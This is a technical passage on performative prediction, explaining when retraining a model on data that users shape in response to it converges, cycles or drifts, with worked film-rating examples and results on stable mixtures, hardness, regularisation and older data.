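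The four-week chatbot trial by Kirk and colleagues suggests that the effects of repeated exposure can add up. But they never retrained the chatbot on users' responses, so the trial gives no estimate of a + b. None of the feed and chatbot trials described so far alternated retraining with the same people's responses over several rounds. The second version of the music experiment by Salganik and colleagues came closer, but new participants saw each updated ranking, so it showed how influence accumulates across an audience, not within a person.

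Kehrenberg and colleagues give several reasons why nobody seems to have recorded a distribution map from real deployments. Such a dataset would cover only the models researchers had tried, be specific to one model design, and might be expensive or unethical to collect. They also point out that the time people need to adjust varies greatly. Traffic may settle within hours of a change in navigation advice, whereas loan applicants may take years to learn how a new scoring model works.

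A long memory can also make results misleading when a test of convergence retrains two groups from different starting predictions. Suppose the starting predictions are two stars apart and b is 0.05. After one round, the groups' average likings differ by only 0.1 stars, and so do their next predictions, so the models appear to have almost converged. If a is 0.9, the gap then shrinks to about 0.03 stars by round 26. If a is 0.96, it grows to 0.13. The first few rounds would look almost the same in both cases, but with 10,000 users in each group, half a year of weekly retraining would be enough to tell them apart.

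## What can still be guaranteed when the assumptions fail?

When people respond too strongly for the convergence theorem to apply, repeated retraining may cycle or drift, but another method might still find a stable model. If the model is a single number, a simple search can work. Suppose the average rating in the film service changes continuously with the prediction. The service shows 3 stars, the middle of the scale, and checks whether the average rating is higher or lower than 3. If it is higher, some stable prediction lies between 3 and 5, so the service tries 4 next. Each deployment halves the range, so ten deployments locate a stable prediction to within 0.004 stars, however steep the response is.

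Models with many parameters have no such shortcut in general. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that once ρ exceeds 1 by a fixed margin, finding even a roughly stable model is PPAD-complete. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but finding it may mean following a path of exponentially many steps. A fast method for any PPAD-complete problem would also solve all the others quickly. This hardness result holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the model.

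Their construction shows why the problem becomes hard when the contraction ratio ρ is only just above 1. It turns any hard problem of finding a point that a function T leaves unchanged into a population whose data are (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ) when the current model is θ. For small λ, the data mostly copy the current model and move only slightly towards T(θ), so ρ is barely above 1. A model is still stable exactly when T leaves it unchanged. In the worst case, the number of retrainings needed to find a stable model precisely therefore grows exponentially with the number of parameters, whatever method the service uses. In the narrow case where ρ exceeds 1 by at most δ, an efficient method can still find a model that is stable up to an error proportional to δ^(1/4).

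### Randomising among several models

Real populations may be much easier than these invented ones, but if the response jumps, there may be no stable model to find. Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by looking for a stable mixture instead. They borrow a measure from online learning, a field that studies algorithms which choose a model in each round and only then see the data. An algorithm's *regret* after T rounds is

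Regret_T = Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min_θ Σₜ ℓ(zₜ; θ).

An algorithm's regret after T rounds, Regret_T, is the total loss of the models it deployed minus the total loss of the single model that would have done best on the same data. A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average regret, Regret_T/T, shrinks to zero on every possible sequence of data.

Farina and Perdomo prove that if a service picks one of its T models uniformly at random, the resulting mixture is stable to within Regret_T/T, on average over the data it happened to collect. They assume nothing about the distribution map. The argument has three steps:

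1. A no-regret guarantee holds even against an adversary who sees each model and then picks the most damaging data. People who respond to the model, however abruptly, can do no worse than that.
2. Compare the mixture with any fixed rival on fresh data. The difference in their expected losses is the average, over the T deployed models, of the difference on data from each D(θₜ).
3. The service has already observed one sample of each of these differences, because zₜ came from D(θₜ). The sampling errors average out to zero, and the observed differences add up to at most Regret_T.

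Step 3 assumes that redeploying a model would produce the same distribution. The theorem therefore doesn't require people to respond smoothly or weakly, but it still requires them to respond without memory.

The table shows how fast the remaining error shrinks with the number of rounds T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss and response | Single stable model | Stable mixture |
|---|---|---|
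| Strongly convex, smooth loss; ρ below 1 | 1/T | 1/T |
| Same loss; ρ above 1 by a fixed margin | PPAD-complete | 1/T |
| Convex loss; any response | May not exist | 1/√T |
| Squared error or log loss; any response | May not exist | 1/T |

For the film service, with squared error and predictions between one and five stars, the bound after T rounds is 16(1 + ln T)/T. After 100 rounds, it guarantees only that the mixture's average squared error is within 0.9 of the best fixed prediction's. Guaranteeing a gap within 0.13 takes 1,000 rounds, or 19 years of weekly retraining, though the real gap may close much sooner.

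The same approach covers several companies that shape the same data, as navigation apps do. An earlier theorem required the square root of Σρᵢ² to be below 1, where ρᵢ is the contraction ratio of company i. Four apps with ratios of 0.5 violate that condition. If each app instead runs a no-regret algorithm, the joint record of their models is stable, meaning that no app would have done better with one fixed model.

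### The jump example with two kinds of retraining

In the jump example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. A service that retrains on the latest batch loses 1 in every round. Half of its outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so a constant prediction of ½ would have lost only ¼ per round on the same data. The service's average regret therefore stays at ¾, and an equal mixture of the two models it alternates between is not stable.

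If the service instead fits each new model to all the outcomes so far, it predicts their average. Starting from 0, it predicts 0, 1, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, approaching ½. After 100 rounds, there have again been 50 ones and 50 zeros, but the service's average loss is 0.275. No fixed prediction would have had an average loss below 0.25 on those outcomes, so a random choice among the 100 models is stable to within 0.025.

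A loss of ¼ is also the best any single model can achieve in this example, as Farina and Perdomo point out. But predicting 50% for every toss of a fair coin gives the same loss, so although the service is no longer badly wrong, it has not learned to predict anything.

The example also shows that the result does not apply to repeated retraining as the classical theorem defines it. Farina and Perdomo call both procedures retraining, but they acknowledge that theirs uses the whole history and then randomises.

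### What a stable mixture can hide

The guarantee covers the mixture of models, not the latest model alone. In the jump example, the model after 100 rounds predicts ½, and the outcome is then 0 every time. A company that deployed only this model would want to replace it as soon as it saw the new data. Even a company that randomised among the models could find errors by sorting the data by model. The outcome was always 1 after a model that predicted just below ½ and always 0 after one that predicted ½, so each model fits its own data badly and the mixture looks good only when the data are pooled.

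The definition also measures rival models' errors on the data that occurred, even if those models would have led to different data. Suppose a film's average rating is 3 stars whatever the service predicts, but the prediction affects how much viewers disagree. When the service shows 3, half the viewers give 5 stars and half give 1. When it shows 2 or 4, they all give 3, and between these points the disagreement changes evenly. Retraining settles on 3 after one round, with a squared error of 4. On the data that this prediction produced, a prediction of 4 would have had an error of 5, so 3 counts as stable. But if the service had shown 4, the error would have been 1. If it can show anything from 2 to 4 stars, the stable prediction has the largest error. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that earlier work found cases like this, and they leave open what would rule them out.

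They also extend their theorem to people whose behaviour depends on the entire history of models, even if that memory never fades. They prove that the sequence of deployed models does about as well as any fixed model would have done on the data that appeared, even if people keep changing throughout. In the earlier example where a liking for crime films grew by 1% a round, a liking that starts 0.1 stars above its usual level ends up almost 2 stars above it after 300 rounds. A service that predicts each round's liking from the last is never off by more than 0.02 stars. This easily beats any fixed prediction, so the service's sequence of models counts as stable even though its users' tastes move across nearly half the scale. The service also can't go back and randomise among the old models, because its users have changed since those models were deployed.

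The theorem still requires a convex loss. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) show that without convexity, even an approximately stable mixture may not exist. Their counterexample uses the loss 1 − (z − θ)², which rewards predictions for being far from the outcome. If the outcome always copies a prediction between 0 and 1, every deployed model loses 1. But on the data from any mixture, at least one of the constant predictions 0 and 1 would have lost at most ¾. This loss is artificial, but the losses of neural networks are generally not convex in their parameters either. Mofakhami and colleagues dropped the assumption of convexity in the parameters, but they had to assume that people respond even more smoothly.

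### Does this prevent runaway retraining?

Farina and Perdomo argue that stability matters because it breaks the loop in which each new model causes the shift that prompts the next one. With a stable mixture, no single replacement would have done better, so a developer has no reason to keep retraining. They suggest that common practice may already be stabilising, because gradient descent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret algorithm for convex losses.

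The argument works for a developer who judges models on the pooled record, and it works for responses that jump, where the classical theorem offers nothing. But much of the protection comes from inertia. If the film service fits its prediction to all past ratings and users have a response slope of s, round t multiplies the error by

1 − (1 − s)/t.

With a slope of 1.2, a service that starts 0.1 stars above the stable prediction of 3 and retrains on the latest batch passes 4.5 stars after 15 rounds. If it retrains on all past ratings, it still drifts that far, but it takes about half a million rounds, which is too slow to matter in practice. Using all past ratings also delays the response to real changes in taste, because after 200 rounds a new batch makes up only 0.5% of the data. Companies often retrain on recent data because older data are out of date, but the jump example shows that retraining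 on the latest batch alone can have high regret forever.

A stable mixture can therefore remove a developer's reason to keep replacing models, but it does not prevent runaway change in their users, which is the more serious concern for a recommender or a chatbot.

### Finding a mixture with few deployments

No-regret algorithms may need a very large number of deployments. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo note that a platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen models a year. After each deployment, their method uses the average gradient on the new data to find which direction would reduce the loss, then discards the possible models that lie in the opposite direction. At the end, it calculates how much weight each deployed model should have in the mixture.

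In the jump example, this amounts to repeated halving. The service deploys ½ and observes 0, so it tries ¼. It then observes 1, so it tries ⅜, and so on. Its tenth model is about 0.499. An equal mixture of this model and ½ is stable to within 0.0005, which is 50 times closer than the mixture of 100 models above.

With d parameters and a permitted error of δ, the method needs roughly d × ln(1/δ) deployments, multiplied by a constant and further logarithmic factors. Before those multipliers, ten parameters and an error of 0.01 require about 46 deployments. For a network with a million parameters, the number is impractically large. Farina and Perdomo prove that, when δ is below 1/d, no method can do much better in the worst case.

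The same paper shows that if the classical conditions hold and ρ is at most 1, the service can average the parameters of the models in such a mixture to get a single stable model. This works even at ρ = 1, where retraining may alternate forever. In the jump example, however, the average is close to ½, which isn't stable, so the service has to keep randomising.

### Penalties on large parameters

A penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² raises the curvature of the loss from γ to γ + λ, which lowers the contraction ratio to εβ/(γ + λ). A large enough λ brings this ratio below 1 for any finite ε. Convergence then no longer requires people to respond weakly, but they must still respond without jumps or memory.

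The drawback is that the model is no longer trained only for accuracy. For the film users who react against the prediction and give 6.6 − 1.2m stars, setting λ = 1 lowers the ratio from 1.2 to 0.8, and retraining settles on a prediction of 2.44 stars. Users then give 3.67 stars, so the prediction is 1.2 stars too low, and further retraining doesn't correct it. Even the smallest penalty that stops the swings would leave the prediction more than half a star too low.

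The same penalty does more harm when users amplify the prediction and give −0.6 + 1.2m stars, limited to between one and five. Without the penalty, predictions of 1, 3 and 5 stars are all stable. With it, a service that starts at 5 moves to 3.33, 2.27, 1.41 and then 1, where it stays. The penalty has removed every stable prediction except the lowest, which is the danger that Anagnostides and colleagues warn of. A penalty on the distance from 3 stars would avoid this, but choosing it requires knowing the answer in advance. In reinforcement learning, as the earlier calculation showed, the penalty that the proof requires can be so large that rewards hardly affect the policy.

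If the response jumps, no penalty satisfies the theorem's assumptions, though a large one may still stop the cycle. With λ = 3 in the jump example, the prediction can't rise above 0.4. It settles at 0.4, where every outcome is 1.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) assumes that part of the outcome, such as the intrinsic quality of a film, does not depend on the model. Suitably regularised retraining then converges to the direction of this stable signal, however small the signal is relative to the model's influence.

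A linear model shows how this can happen. In the regression described earlier, each retraining turns the parameters θ into θ₀ + sθ, where θ₀ reflects what people would do without predictions. Suppose the service rescales the parameters to length 1 after every round. Adding θ₀ each time then gradually turns the parameters toward its direction. If s is 10 and θ₀ has length 1, the angle between the model and θ₀ eventually shrinks to about 10/11 of its previous size each round, from almost any starting point. The service learns the relative importance of the features but not the size of their effects, which the rescaling discards. Instead of assuming that people respond weakly, this approach assumes that the model's predictions don't affect part of their behaviour. That is plausible for the quality of a film, but less so for a taste that the recommender created.

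### Training on older data

Retraining on older data as well as the latest batch can also relax the limit on how strongly people respond. Khorsandi and colleagues prove that averaging the last two datasets raises the limit in their prediction-based version of the theory from 1 to about 1.155. They also show that there is little room for further gains, because under the original assumptions no weighted combination of past datasets can guarantee to shrink the error by more than a factor of ρ/2 per round.

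In the one-number model, averaging the last two batches lets retraining converge for slopes down to −2 instead of −1, and using all past data removes the lower limit. The upper limit stays at 1 in both cases. Older data therefore help when people react against predictions, because averaging cancels out the swings, but not when people amplify predictions with a slope above 1, because every past batch then errs in the same direction.

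They can also make retraining much slower where it would have converged anyway. With a slope of 0.3, 11% of the starting error remains after five rounds if the service trains on all past data, compared with 0.2% if it uses only the latest batch. With a slope of 0.9, 59% remains after 100 rounds, compared with 0.003%. Storage and computing time per round also grow in proportion to the number of datasets.

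In a credit-scoring simulation with programmed borrowers, Khorsandi and colleagues found that adding a second dataset nearly halved the change in loss caused by each deployment in the early rounds, and that further datasets reduced it less. The proofs still assume that people's response is bounded and does not depend on the past, and old data become misleading if people have changed permanently.

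### When the model reaches only some of the data

People's behaviour also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data in round t as a blend,

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αPₜ,

where α is the share of the data that the model does not affect and Pₜ is the distribution of that share. The blend can also vary over time. The condition for convergence becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ < 1, so people who do respond may respond more strongly. They must still do so smoothly and without memory.

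If a quarter of the film service's users never see its predictions, a slope of 1.2 among the others becomes 0.9 overall, and retraining converges. But the stable prediction moves whenever the unaffected users' ratings change. If their average rating rises by 0.1 stars, this directly adds 0.025 stars to the overall average. The other users' responses amplify this rise tenfold, so the stable prediction moves by 0.25 stars, and each retraining closes only a tenth of the gap. If outside conditions shifted every few weeks, the service's predictions would never catch up with the stable one.

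Lee and Zrnic's bound has the same structure. The total excess loss over deploying each round's stable model grows with the total distance that the stable model moves. They illustrate this with a simulation based on the credit records of 30,000 people. A larger α made retraining more accurate relative to the stable models when the unaffected share had a fixed distribution, but less accurate when that distribution changed at random every round.

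A service could create an unaffected share by hiding its predictions from randomly chosen users. To bring a slope of 1.2 below 1, it would have to hide them from more than a sixth of its users. It would also have to hide other people's ratings from this group, since the predictions influence those ratings.
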